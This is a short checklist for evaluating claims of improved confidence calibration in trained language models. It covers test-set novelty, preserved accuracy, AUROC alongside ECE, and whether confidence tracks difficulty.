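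1. **Were the test tasks really unseen?** Moving from one mathematics set to another is a small shift. Look for a change of subject and answer format, and check that nobody used the new sets to choose settings or saved versions of the model. For everyday reasoning, the tests should include benchmarks such as CommonsenseQA, with a separate result for each.

2. **Did accuracy hold up?** Compare it with both the untrained model and a version trained only for right answers. RLCR's result on GPQA-Diamond at 30B would fail this check. The share of unusable replies should stay the same too.

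3. **Did discrimination improve along with ECE?** Read AUROC for each test set separately. If it stays flat while ECE falls, the model has probably just lowered its confidence in general. Shuffling the confidence numbers within each set shows how much of the ECE gain survives without any link to particular answers.

4. **Does confidence fall on harder sets?** Compare the change in mean confidence with the change in accuracy. A fall of 10 points against 39 is far too small, and a model that says 80% on every set has learned only the average accuracy of its training questions.
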